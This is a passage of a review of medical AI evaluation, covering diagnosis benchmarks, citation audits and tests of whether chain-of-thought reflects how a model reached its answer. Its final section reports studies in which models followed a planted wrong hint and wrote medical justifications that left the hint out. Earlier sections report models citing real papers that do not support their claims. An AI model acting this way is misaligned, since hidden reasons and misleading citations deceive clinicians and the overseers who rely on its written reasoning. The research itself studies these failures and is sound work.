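The 21 doctors in the 2025 study had a median of 12 years' experience. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, on which the models did slightly better than on the full set, so this choice did not favour the models. But the doctors could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the cases are published online. They spent about 12 minutes per case, and the best doctor got 41% right. In practice, doctors look things up when a case baffles them, so their 20% accuracy here is weak evidence of how well doctors diagnose in ordinary care.

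A newer version of the study, which *Science* published on 22 October 2026, deals with this objection. EconoTimes reports in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) that MAI-DxO scored 83%, while physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. Looking things up therefore closed 14 points of the 61-point gap. A cheaper version of the system scored 81%.

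Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) repeats the researchers' summary that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The summary is correct, but the doctors were not specialists working together, as Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out. A family doctor would refer patients like these, and several specialists might then discuss the case. Nori and colleagues accept this and ask whether a model should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. A team would surely score higher than 36%, but nobody has measured how much higher.

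Every patient in the 304 cases also has a disease notable enough for an article. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone would lose no points, and the 2025 study could not measure false alarms. The *Science* version adds a set of more typical emergency cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The gap on these cases is 33 points rather than 47, and it would probably shrink further among patients with common complaints such as colds and back pain.

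Memorisation is a smaller concern, because in 2025 the system did about as well on the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. These cases are a weaker test of newer models, whose training data may include them.

### Does the model ask for the right evidence?

A model can reach the correct diagnosis without asking sensible questions along the way. In *DiagTrace*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore tell the model the diagnosis at the start and ask it to recover the evidence behind it. They converted 510 published case reports into lists of about 12 events each, such as a scan, a biopsy or a response to treatment. The model has 15 turns, and each request reveals at most one event.

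In this November 2026 test, Kimi K2.5 and three small, cheap models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) completed the same 225 cases. They recovered between 58% (GPT-4.1 mini) and 67% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of the events. On average they stopped after 10 to 12 turns, with much of the evidence still unseen.

The models requested some kinds of evidence far more often than others. They requested pathology results in 74–86% of the reports that contained them, compared with 25–42% for the physical examination and 6–24% for treatment. The low figure for treatment is partly an artefact, because a patient's response to a drug adds little once a model has identified the diagnosis. Neglecting the physical examination is harder to justify, because it is inexpensive and, in a real clinic, often determines which scan to order.

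Wang and colleagues also ran a checklist that asked the same questions in every case, whatever the replies. On a sample of 16 cases, all four models recovered more events than the checklist. GPT-4.1 mini led by only two percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by ten, and either lead could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash led by 16 points and Kimi K2.5 by 21. The two smaller leads suggest that a model can appear to investigate a case while doing little better than a checklist.

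DiagTrace's scores for the order of requests deserve less weight. The reference order is the order in which each report presents the case, and two annotators found discrepancies in both cases they checked from start to finish. The study also has no scores for doctors, so it's unclear whether recovering two thirds of the events is a poor result.

### Marking the reasoning against reference steps

Researchers can also grade a model's written explanation of its diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues review two benchmarks for this. MedR-Bench contains 1,453 cases from published case reports, 957 about diagnosis and 496 about treatment, each with reference reasoning taken from the report. MedThink-Bench contains 500 difficult questions from ten areas of medicine. Experts wrote a rationale for each question, and a model grader checks the answer for the expected intermediate points.

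For the invented patient, the reference might have four steps: notice the raised enzymes, calculate FIB-4, place 4.0 in the high range and recommend a second test. A model that noticed the enzymes and recommended elastography without calculating anything would cover two of the four, although its advice is right. Scoring each step helps expose lucky guesses, but it also penalises sound shortcuts, since a liver specialist might order the scan based on the diabetes and platelet count alone. Case reports are also poor models of reasoning because their writers already know the outcome, so the published reasoning is tidier than anyone's thinking at the time.

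The scores from MedThink-Bench's grader correlate strongly with expert judgement, a result Jiang and colleagues call promising but not settled. Correlation does not show that the scores are accurate, because a grader that scored every answer 20 points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. Neither benchmark tests whether the reasoning is faithful.

Medical educators use R-IDEA to score the reasoning in the notes that trainees write when they admit a patient. Its four parts are a summary that interprets the case, a differential diagnosis, an explanation of the reasoning, and alternatives. The summary is the most useful part for testing models. "A 60-year-old with diabetes, fatty liver and blood results that suggest advanced scarring" shows more understanding than a list of the same results, and a checklist of steps can easily miss the difference. Markers also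 agree fairly well when they use R-IDEA, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for the parts of the original version, IDEA. But R-IDEA was designed for a single note, so it does not capture how someone's thinking changes as results arrive.

### Changing a diagnosis when new evidence arrives

The script concordance test, another tool from medical education, measures that change. Each item gives a patient, a hypothesis and one new fact, and the test-taker rates how the fact alters the hypothesis on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). For the invented patient, the hypothesis might be advanced fibrosis, and the new fact might be that the patient had an acute infection when the blood was taken. An infection can distort FIB-4, so fibrosis becomes somewhat less likely.

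Experts won't all choose the same number, and the usual scoring method allows for that:

credit = (experts who chose this answer) / (experts who chose the most popular answer)

Suppose that six of ten experts choose −1, three choose 0 and one chooses −2. Answering −1 earns full credit, 0 earns 0.5 and −2 earns 0.17. An expert picked at random from this panel would on average earn

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17 ≈ 0.77

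so even experts fall well short of 100%.

In 2025, McCoy and colleagues collected 750 validated script concordance test items from ten international datasets and used them to compare ten leading models with students, residents and senior physicians. According to Jiang and colleagues, even the models trained to reason at length scored far lower than they do on multiple-choice exams. That gap means little by itself, because most experts can't reach the top mark on a script concordance test either. The pattern of answers is more informative, because the models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely, which means they treated weak evidence as strong and irrelevant evidence as relevant.

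Jiang and colleagues suggest that training models to write chains of thought may encourage them to commit too early. That's plausible, but models might also use the ends of the scale more freely than doctors do. Asking for probabilities instead and checking them against patient outcomes could help show which explanation is right. ER-Reason moves the method closer to practice. It draws on notes from 3,437 emergency patients and includes 194 cases written by physicians, with 787 items on how each new piece of evidence should shift the diagnosis.

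Rao and colleagues found a related weakness in 2026. They took 21 leading models through 29 standard vignettes in stages, from the first differential to the final diagnosis and management. The models did best at the last two stages and worst at the first. They tended to settle on one diagnosis while several were still plausible, which doctors call premature closure. A test that scored only the final diagnosis would have missed this. Settling early does no harm in a vignette, where the deciding result always arrives in the end, but in a clinic a model that settles too early may never suggest the test that would produce that result.

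It is less clear how firmly this habit is built into the models. MAI-DxO gives one role on its panel the job of arguing against the leading diagnosis, to prevent premature closure. In the cases that Nori and colleagues inspected, the panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed course where plain o3 did not. Better instructions can apparently remove some of the problem, but a doctor who pastes a case into an ordinary chatbot won't usually supply them.

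Uncertainty can also disappear when a model summarises a record. If a radiologist writes "possible early cirrhosis" and the model shortens it to "cirrhosis", the next doctor reads a diagnosis that nobody made. Du and colleagues (2026) have studied whether models preserve diagnostic uncertainty. Jiang and colleagues consider such tests promising but so far of limited use for reasoning over long free-text records.

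### Physicians and models on the same cases

Brodeur and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Science* in 2026. They tested OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, in five experiments and compared it with several hundred physicians. The experiments covered listing possible diagnoses, setting out the reasoning, drawing up a differential for triage, estimating probabilities and planning management. Expert physicians judged the answers. In a further study at an academic hospital, they compared second opinions from o1 and from doctors on real emergency patients.

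The model did as well as or better than the physicians at triage from written information and at reasoning under uncertainty. epocrates, in *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), concludes that such models may give good second opinions on diagnosis and management, especially early in care, when information is limited.

Rao and colleagues found that models were weakest early in care. The two findings are compatible, because a model can do worse on its first differential than on its later work and still do better than doctors. Rao and colleagues compared models' early work with the same models' later work, and almost anybody does worse with less information. Brodeur and colleagues compared a model with doctors who had the same limited information.

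The conflict with McCoy and colleagues is similar. Doctors often estimate probabilities badly, so a model can be overconfident and still outperform them. This comparison matters more to a hospital that wants a second opinion, while the model's absolute weaknesses matter to one that is considering letting it work alone, because no doctor would be there to reconsider the differential diagnosis.

The emergency study used real patients, which makes it stronger evidence than any vignette. But o1 worked only from text. Staff had already decided what to ask, examine and write down, and unlike o1, they could see how ill the patient looked. The study therefore tested interpreting evidence more than gathering it, and DiagTrace suggests that gathering is a separate skill. According to M3 Global Research, a market research company, both the Brodeur and Rao teams think more research is needed, with clinical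 trials as the proposed next step.

### Diagnosis compared with management

Results on management are harder to reconcile. Rao and colleagues found that management was among the models' strongest stages. In The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), Dr Andrew Parsons argues that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. Gong and colleagues collected figures of 50–60% for treatment planning and 45–55% for difficult diagnoses, but these come from separate benchmarks with different models, so the five-point difference is not evidence that models are better at treatment planning.

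Part of the disagreement is probably about what "management" means. Once a vignette has established the diagnosis, choosing the standard treatment is often a matter of recall, which models are very good at. Weighing options for a particular person also depends on that person's circumstances. The guideline may recommend elastography, but the nearest scanner might be three hours away, and the patient might be caring for a dying spouse and want to wait. A model can discuss these circumstances sensibly if someone mentions them, but vignettes seldom include them.

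The sequential tests add little on management because most of them stop too soon. Microsoft's benchmark ends each case at the diagnosis. DiagTrace includes treatment, but only as something to ask about. MedR-Bench has 496 treatment cases, but it compares the model's plan with the one described in a single published report. A proper sequential test of management would continue past the diagnosis, add new information, such as that the scan was inconclusive or that the patient had stopped the new tablets because of nausea, and then score what the model changed.

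## Can an answer be traced to the medical evidence behind it?

Suppose a model advises elastography for the invented patient and links to a guideline. The doctor can rely on that link only if the guideline exists, supports the advice, is current, and applies to a 60-year-old with diabetes and fatty liver. The 2017 British guidelines, for example, are real, but their upper FIB-4 threshold is higher than the one usually used today.

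*When fluency outpaces provenance* draws a similar distinction and argues that a displayed citation often shows only whether the source exists. Existence is the easiest thing to check automatically, because a program can look up a title or a web address. Checking whether the source supports the answer requires reading it, checking whether it is current requires knowing whether anything has replaced it, and checking whether it applies requires knowing the patient. Most audits check only whether the source exists and whether it supports the answer.

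### How retrieval supplies sources

A model without a search tool writes a reference the way it writes everything else, by predicting the next piece of text, so it may cite a paper that nobody wrote. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model real documents to work from. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, describe the usual steps. Developers choose a collection of guidelines and papers, split it into passages and convert each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system converts the question in the same way and ranks the passages, usually by cosine similarity:

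similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction. The system adds the top passages to the prompt, and the model answers using both the question and the passages.

Retrieval mostly solves the problem of invented sources, but the other three checks can still fail. The model may mix what it has just read with what it learned in training and attach one citation to the whole sentence. The collection may contain both an old guideline and its replacement, and ranking by similarity does not account for dates. A question about FIB-4 in fatty liver may also retrieve a passage about FIB-4 in hepatitis C, because the wording is very similar.

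Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts check each stage on 200 questions, which GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered with and without retrieval. Only 22% of the 16 passages retrieved per question were relevant, and together they covered just 33% of the statements a correct answer needed. The models also selected poorly from these passages. Only 41% of the retrieved passages GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it used only 49% of the relevant passages retrieved. Retrieval made GPT-4o's answers up to 6% less factual and Llama's more than 5% less complete.

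The low coverage is a more serious problem than the 22%, since a model can't cite evidence it never received. The 22% may be low partly because the system always fetched 16 passages, and a narrow question may have only three or four good ones. Removing irrelevant passages and rewriting the question before the search raised GPT-4o's results by 3.4% on MedMCQA and Llama's by 12%.

A passage may also support an answer without the model having used it to produce that answer. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an experiment in which van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of a model with retrieval. They found that whether the model cited a passage was separable from whether its statement came from that passage.

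### SourceCheckup

In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024; journal version 2025), Wu, Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup, an automated audit. They took 1,200 web pages, 400 each from the Mayo Clinic's patient pages, the doctors' reference UpToDate and the Reddit forum AskDocs, and had GPT-4 write a question from each page. Five models answered the questions and listed web addresses as sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into single medical statements, and a program downloaded the cited pages.

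Finally, GPT-4 compared every statement with every source in the same answer. A statement counted as supported if at least one source contained the information. This rule is generous, because a statement can get credit from a link that the model attached to a different sentence. Wu and colleagues chose it because some models put a link after each statement and others listed all the links at the end.

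Three US doctors assessed 284 of the pairs to check how well GPT-4 worked as the judge. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time and with the individual doctors 81–88%. The doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time, so GPT-4 did about as well as another doctor would have.

| Model (January 2024) | Web addresses that worked | Statements supported | Answers with every statement supported |
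|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

The often-quoted finding that 50–90% of answers are not fully supported by their sources comes from the last column. Web search nearly eliminated dead links but left almost a third of statements without support. Doctors rechecked 110 of these statements and confirmed that 105 were unsupported.

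GPT-4 with web search fell short partly because it gave no sources in more than a fifth of its answers, despite being told to include them. Among the answers that had sources, at least two thirds were fully supported (0.54 / 0.8 ≈ 0.68). Sources fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% of its answers to questions based on Reddit posts, which are closer to what patients ask.

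The models are old, but the 2025 version of the study found similar results for GPT-4o with web search. About 30% of its statements were unsupported. SourceCheckup measures only whether a reader could confirm a statement from the links provided, so an unsupported statement can still be true, and a model could get a perfect score by copying a web page.

### Audits of newer models and clinical tools

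Nearly all of a model's references can now pass the existence check even when most are irrelevant. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) gave models that couldn't look up papers 36 test scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases. They told the models to support every claim with a PubMed number, which identifies a paper in the main US index of medical research. Of the 577 different numbers Claude Opus 4.6 gave, only 6% didn't exist, but 79% belonged to papers in unrelated fields. The other 15% counted as relevant merely because they concerned some disease of nerve or muscle.

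PubMed assigns its numbers in sequence, so even a made-up number will usually belong to a real paper. The high share of real papers is therefore weak evidence that the models are not producing random digits, although Ahmed and colleagues take it as a sign of this. For the same reason, a doctor who checks only that a number leads to a paper will learn almost nothing about whether the model made the number up.

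Their own system, which stores medical facts together with the papers they came from, cited only papers in the right field. They also had GPT-4.1 compare 200 of the system's claims with the abstracts of the cited papers. They report 99% agreement, but this counts every abstract that did not contradict the claim, and only 53% of the abstracts directly supported it.

In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge whether a paper's title and abstract support a claim. They used it to check GPT-4o's and GPT-5's answers to 40 medical questions. When the models were told to cite PubMed ID numbers, every number matched a paper, but 86% of the GPT-5 claims with a matched number were not supported by the paper cited. With ordinary reference styles, between 45% and 53% of GPT-5's claims with a traceable source were unsupported. GPT-4o's results were about as poor.

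The same team also ran the checker on 57,000 cited statements from published clinical guidelines, which people wrote. By the same rule, about 46% of those were unsupported. Annotators reviewed 100 statements that the checker had marked as contradicting their source and confirmed 32, which suggests that 1–2% of all the statements contradict the paper they cite. It's hard to believe that nearly half of guideline citations are bad, so the supporting detail is probably often in the full text, which the checker never read. GPT-5's rate is probably inflated for the same reason, so these figures do not show that it cites less accurately than guideline writers do. But GPT-5 presumably cites papers that nobody can find more often than a guideline committee would.

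Google's AI-written search summaries also did poorly in October 2026. *Does the Citation Matter?* used an automated checker on 3,474 of them. The checker could compare about half of their 24,060 statements with a cited page, and the page supported 47% of those. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Across both groups, a reader could confirm about a third of the statements (5,735 of 17,171) from the links.

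Tools built for clinicians do better at citing real papers. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations. DeepSeek invented 13 of its 39 citations, and ChatGPT-4o invented 5 of its 33. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none, but 34 of its 40 citations mentioned a guideline too vaguely to look up. These counts don't measure whether the cited sources support the answers.

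*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* has the same limit. About 49% of the model's citations on orthopaedic guidelines matched the PubMed record in every detail. The study calls this an upper bound on reliability, but it counted a typo the same as an invented author. Some of the citations that didn't match may therefore still lead a reader to the right paper.

### What counts as support

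Guidelines seldom mention a particular patient's numbers, so a doctor almost always has to make a small inference to apply them. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) gives an example involving eGFR, a blood test result that measures kidney function. The model wrote that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no dose adjustment, and cited a passage advising against the drug below 30. Two physicians accepted 82% of inferences like this one, while GPT-5.5, the automated judge, accepted 68%. The judge and the physicians agreed closely overall (a kappa of 0.82), but audits that rely on such a judge may be somewhat too strict in borderline cases.

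*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) requires the model to copy out the passage it relies on, so a doctor can check a claim by reading one sentence instead of a forty-page guideline. A program checks whether the quotation appears in the cited section, and a model judges whether it fully supports the claim. The main measure is the share of claims that pass both tests.

Longer documents are harder to score. In *MedProbeBench*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 17 models and research agents write reference entries on tumours and compared them with 50 entries from the World Health Organization's classification. The best system scored 0.631 out of 1 overall. One part of the score is weak evidence of good sourcing because 40% of it depends on the number of references. A system could earn that 40% by citing enough irrelevant papers.

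### Current sources for the right patient

There is little evidence on how up to date the models' citations are. Jin and colleagues estimated the age of citations from their PubMed ID numbers, which are higher for newer papers. By this estimate, human experts' citations dated from 2016 on average, and the models' citations were older. But an old paper may still be the best evidence, so age alone doesn't show that a citation is outdated.

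*Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026) examined whether OpenEvidence's answers apply where the clinician works. In mid-2025, 11 clinicians in six countries put ten common cases to the tool, giving their institution and country in each prompt. The raters considered 88% of the answers completely or almost entirely accurate. But most references came from the United States regardless of where the question came from, and none came from the Global South. For a child with a fever in Kenya, the tool did not suggest malaria. The study is small and its authors rated the answers themselves, but leaving out malaria is a dangerous mistake that checking links would not catch.

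### Med Evidence Bench

A benchmark's own marking criteria need sources too. In November 2026, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* introduced Med Evidence Bench, in which a reader can trace each medical criterion back to a passage in a document. It has 1,536 items at three levels:

| Level | Items | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question that names the guideline |
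| Standardised scenarios | 852 | A clinical question and the facts needed to answer it |
| Laboratory records | 365 | A full laboratory report from a real patient, with no stated problem |

The last two levels separate skills that most benchmarks mix together. Zhao, Yang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, define "evidence application" as using a rule correctly when the question is clear. In "evidence activation", the model must first notice that there is a problem, as in the question about diabetes tablets.

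Fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals worked on the criteria. Each medical criterion links to a claim, the claim to an evidence record, and the record to the exact passage in the source. For the invented patient, the criterion might be "places a FIB-4 of 4.0 in the high-risk range". The claim would be that a value above 2.67 indicates a high risk of advanced fibrosis. The evidence record would give the guideline's title, year, version, region and target population, and the passage would be the sentence that sets the threshold.

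A language model checked the criteria against about 40,000 documents for mismatches in age, illness, units, country and other conditions. Physicians made the final decisions. If a later guideline changed a threshold, the team could find every criterion that depended on it, although they have not yet tested this on a real guideline revision.

This chain makes the marks traceable, but not the models' answers. Nobody opened the sources the models cited. The benchmark tests a model's sourcing only through criteria that require the model to state a rule and name its source.

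### A score that falls to zero

The main measure is the Evidence Trace Score (ETS):

ETS = Σ (points earned on items with no safety-critical error) / Σ (points available on all items)

Presenting uncertain evidence as a definite diagnosis counts as a safety-critical error, and announcing cirrhosis in the invented patient would be an example. The sample rubric used earlier to explain HealthBench had 22 positive points and deducted 8 for that mistake. The two formulas treat the same replies very differently:

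| Reply | HealthBench formula | ETS |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question and recommends elastography | 15/22 ≈ 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Also announces cirrhosis | 7/22 ≈ 0.32 | 0 |
| Also announces cirrhosis, but asks about alcohol | 14/22 ≈ 0.64 | 0 |

A model can no longer make up for a dangerous statement by adding useful ones. The drawback is that the size of the penalty stops mattering, so a minor safety error lowers the score as much as a potentially fatal one. Leaving out a required calculation can also count as safety-critical, so a reply could lose every point for omitting FIB-4.

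### Results on three levels

Ten systems took the test. On guideline knowledge they scored between 0.975 and 0.997, or 311 to 318 correct answers out of 319. The range was 0.292–0.658 on standardised scenarios and 0.182–0.447 on laboratory records. Six of the ten show how much the order changed:

| System | Standardised scenarios | Laboratory records |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 (medical) | 0.658 | 0.374 |
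| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.448 | 0.213 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.442 | 0.345 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.374 | 0.313 |
| OpenEvidence (medical) | 0.363 | 0.447 |
| Spark X2 | 0.292 | 0.182 |

The rank correlation between these two levels was only 0.19, though with ten systems the true value could be anywhere from −0.51 to 0.73. The two medical systems ranked first and second overall, but two systems are too few to settle the dispute over whether clinical tools beat general models, particularly as OpenEvidence was tested through its website and no Claude or Gemini model was included.

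Zhao, Yang and colleagues also divided the marking of laboratory records into six stages. Applied to the invented patient, they would look like this:

| Stage | What a good reply would do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Identify information | Pick out the AST, ALT and platelet results | 0.770 |
| Calculate | Work out a FIB-4 of 4.0 without being asked | 0.392 |
| Match evidence | State the 2.67 rule and name a guideline | 0.165 |
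| Apply evidence | Check that the rule fits this patient and conclude that the risk is high | 0.366 |
| Recommend | Suggest elastography or an ELF test | 0.160 |
| Avoid critical errors | Not announce cirrhosis or misreport a result | 0.955 |

On average, the models usually noticed abnormal results but often failed to calculate anything from them. The high score in the last row means only that they rarely made the listed errors.

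### Can the grader judge these answers?

The model gpt-oss-120b graded the open-ended answers. To check its grading, three senior physicians independently graded DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers to 159 of the laboratory items, making 1,296 judgements each. gpt-oss-120b had a macro-F1 of 0.930 and a kappa of 0.861 against the physicians' majority vote. The physicians averaged a macro-F1 of 0.904 and a kappa of 0.810 when the team compared each of them with the other two, using a fourth physician to settle disagreements.

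Agreement was weakest on applying evidence, where the grader's kappa fell to 0.697 and the physicians' ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. Deciding whether a rule fits a patient often takes judgement, as with the drug dose and the eGFR of 72. The team did not check the grader on standardised scenarios or on any other model's answers, so the evidence that it is reliable is good but narrow.

### What the low scores can support

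Zhao, Yang and colleagues conclude that recalling a guideline does not ensure that a model will use it for a particular patient. The results fit that conclusion, but the low scores have other causes too. The prompts asked the models to interpret a case, not to name sources, so a model could correctly say that the invented patient's risk of fibrosis is high and still lose the points for matching evidence. This probably happened often, because every model scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it, and it is hard to apply a rule without knowing it.

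If all the positive criteria for laboratory records had equal weight, the average stage scores would combine to about 0.33. Leaving out evidence matching would raise that only to about 0.40, so the missing citations explain part of the low score but not most of it. Scores for recommendations may be low for a similar reason, since a model asked to interpret a report may not go on to suggest the next test.

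The choice of sources could also lower the scores. Most were Chinese guidelines, and a model that relied on an equivalent European one may have received no credit. OpenEvidence nevertheless had the highest score for applying evidence (0.702), so unfamiliarity with Chinese guidance evidently did not hinder every system.

The drop from 0.98 to below 0.45 has the same weakness as the gap Gong and colleagues reported between knowledge and practice tests, because the levels differ in format. A guideline question needs one correct letter, while a laboratory record has about eight criteria. The laboratory record's prompt is also seven times as long as a standardised scenario's.

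Nobody gave the items to doctors either. Doctors seldom name the guideline behind each remark when they read a laboratory report, so they might also score badly on matching evidence. They might do much better at recommending the next test, but without their scores we can't tell whether 0.160 is unusually poor. Rerunning the laboratory records with both doctors and models, and asking them to name their sources, would help distinguish a failure to use evidence from a failure to mention it.

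## Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

A good citation lets a doctor check a claim without knowing how the model arrived at it. Written reasoning reads like a record of how the model worked through the case, and researchers often treat it as one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought. Of the 35 papers about medical AI, 14 relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's computation, for example to work out why the model had made an error.

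But even a correct FIB-4 calculation may have played no part in the model's advice. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation. For the invented patient, they would mean the following:

| Condition | What it requires of the FIB-4 calculation |
|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing the calculation would change the advice |
| Causal dependence | The advice rests on the calculation and not on some other, unstated reason |
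| Completeness | The text leaves out no critical cause, such as a referral letter that already suggested a scan |
| Soundness | The arithmetic and the medicine are right |

Soundness is an odd requirement, as Barez and colleagues partly concede, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would be unsound. It is also the only one of the four requirements that a doctor can check just by reading the written reasoning.

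### Why the test has to change something

Suppose two models write the same calculation and both recommend elastography, but only one relied on the result of 4.0. To tell them apart, a researcher could replace the 4.0 with 1.0 and let each model continue from there. The model that relied on the number should stop recommending the scan, and the other should still recommend it.

Even this result would need careful interpretation, because a model that relied on the number might notice the error, recalculate from the blood results in the question and recommend the scan anyway. Most disputes about faithfulness tests are of this kind. Researchers change something and check whether the answer changes, but more than one explanation fits the result.

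### Deleting the evidence behind a step

In March 2026, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model answered and wrote up to five reasoning steps. The researchers then removed one step at a time and checked whether the answer changed. For each question they calculated

share of causal steps = (steps whose removal changed the answer) / (steps written)

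and averaged this over all the questions. The result was 10% for ChatGPT, 11% for Gemini and 12% for Claude. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the written steps often do not drive the answer.

In the study, each step of the model's reasoning had to include a short quotation from the question. The researchers blanked out the quoted words in the question and had the model answer it again from scratch, so the test measures how far the answer depends on each piece of evidence the model cited. Jiang and colleagues describe this as redacting reasoning steps and call it the closest thing so far to a clinical test of faithfulness, but the prompts in the study's appendix show that the researchers never edited the reasoning.

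One question describes a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair. Under the microscope, his white blood cells contain large bubbles full of microbes. The answer is Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. One reasoning step quotes "recurrent bacterial infections", so the researchers blanked out those words in the question. The next sentence still said that he had been hospitalized several times for bacterial infections, so the model lost almost no information.

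Even a cleaner deletion would probably not have changed the answer, because the silver hair and the unusual cells point to the same disease. A paediatrician who had used all three clues would also keep the diagnosis after losing one. Exam questions often contain several clues, so even faithful reasoning about them would produce a low share of causal steps. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time misses such interactions and gives only a lower bound. A useful control would blank out passages that the model did not cite. If the answer changed just as often, a reader could learn nothing from the citations about which passages mattered.

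The study also reports that removals helped more often than they harmed, and treats this as a sign that the models were justifying their answers after the fact. That conclusion rests on a comparison of rates with different denominators. Removing a step corrected ChatGPT's answer 31% of the time, but only among the eight questions that it had got wrong. It spoiled the answer 5% of the time among the 92 that it had got right:

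0.31 × 8 ≈ 2.5 answers gained; 0.05 × 92 ≈ 4.6 answers lost

Deleting evidence led to a net loss of about two correct answers in 100, which matches the reported fall in accuracy from 92% to 90%. The detailed results show larger falls for Claude (8 points) and Gemini (5 points). The models should do worse without the evidence if they were using it, and they did.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) applies a similar test to clinical questions by deleting text and recording whether the answer changes. It describes its score as measuring how sensitive the answer is to deletions, not the mechanism that produced the answer. That description also fits the deletion test by Afolabi and colleagues.

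### Planting a wrong hint

Hint experiments avoid the problem of overlapping clues because the researchers know what they added. The researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each of their 100 questions, where B was wrong:

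| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

These results are much stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than the deletions are. ChatGPT and Gemini regularly wrote medical justifications for answers they would not otherwise have given, and left out the reason for the switch. Claude often mentioned the hint, but it chose the wrong answer about 80% of the time whether or not it did so.

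The design probably exaggerates both problems. The hint came from the user, who gave no reason to doubt it, and models learn to follow instructions. The prompt called for only two to four sentences of reasoning, which leaves little room to discuss a hint. A program searched for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it could have missed subtler references. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons at greater length before it writes its reply, and may have mentioned the hint there. But doctors would normally read only the reply, and they often supply hints without meaning to, for example by writing "probably alcoholic liver disease" in a referral letter.

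Not every cue has this effect. In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three worked examples in which the right answer was always B. When B was wrong in the next question, the models chose it only 1–2% of the time. Barez and colleagues report that a similar cue lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% in a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. Newer models may be less susceptible to this cue, or the MedQA questions may have been too easy for it to matter.

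Readers' impressions don't help much in spotting this. Five physicians rated the same three models' replies to 30 patient questions from Reddit and gave them almost identical scores for logical consistency, between 4.02 and 4.10 out of 5. The task was different, but no one could have guessed from those scores that only Claude ever mentions a hint.

Ji, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MedOmni-45°*, ran hint experiments on a much larger scale. They took 1,804 medical questions and wrote 14 misleading versions of each, two for each of seven types of hint. Seven models answered the original and misleading versions, giving about 189,000 answers. The researchers measured accuracy, resistance to the hints, and faithfulness, which here largely means acknowledging the hint. They combined the three measures in a plot of safety against performance, where the 45-degree diagonal represents a balance between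 the two. No model got past the diagonal, and QwQ-32B came closest at 43.81°.

An angle is a poor way to summarise these results. If it has its usual meaning, it depends only on the ratio of the two scores:

angle = arctan(safety / performance)

A model that scored 0.3 on both performance and safety would then be at 45°, the same angle as one that scored 0.9 on both. QwQ-32B's angle would mean only that its safety score was about 96% of its performance score. Combining the measures also hides patterns such as Claude's tendency to acknowledge the hint and follow it anyway. A hospital would want to see the three scores separately.

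### Can reasoning be faithful if it leaves out the hint?

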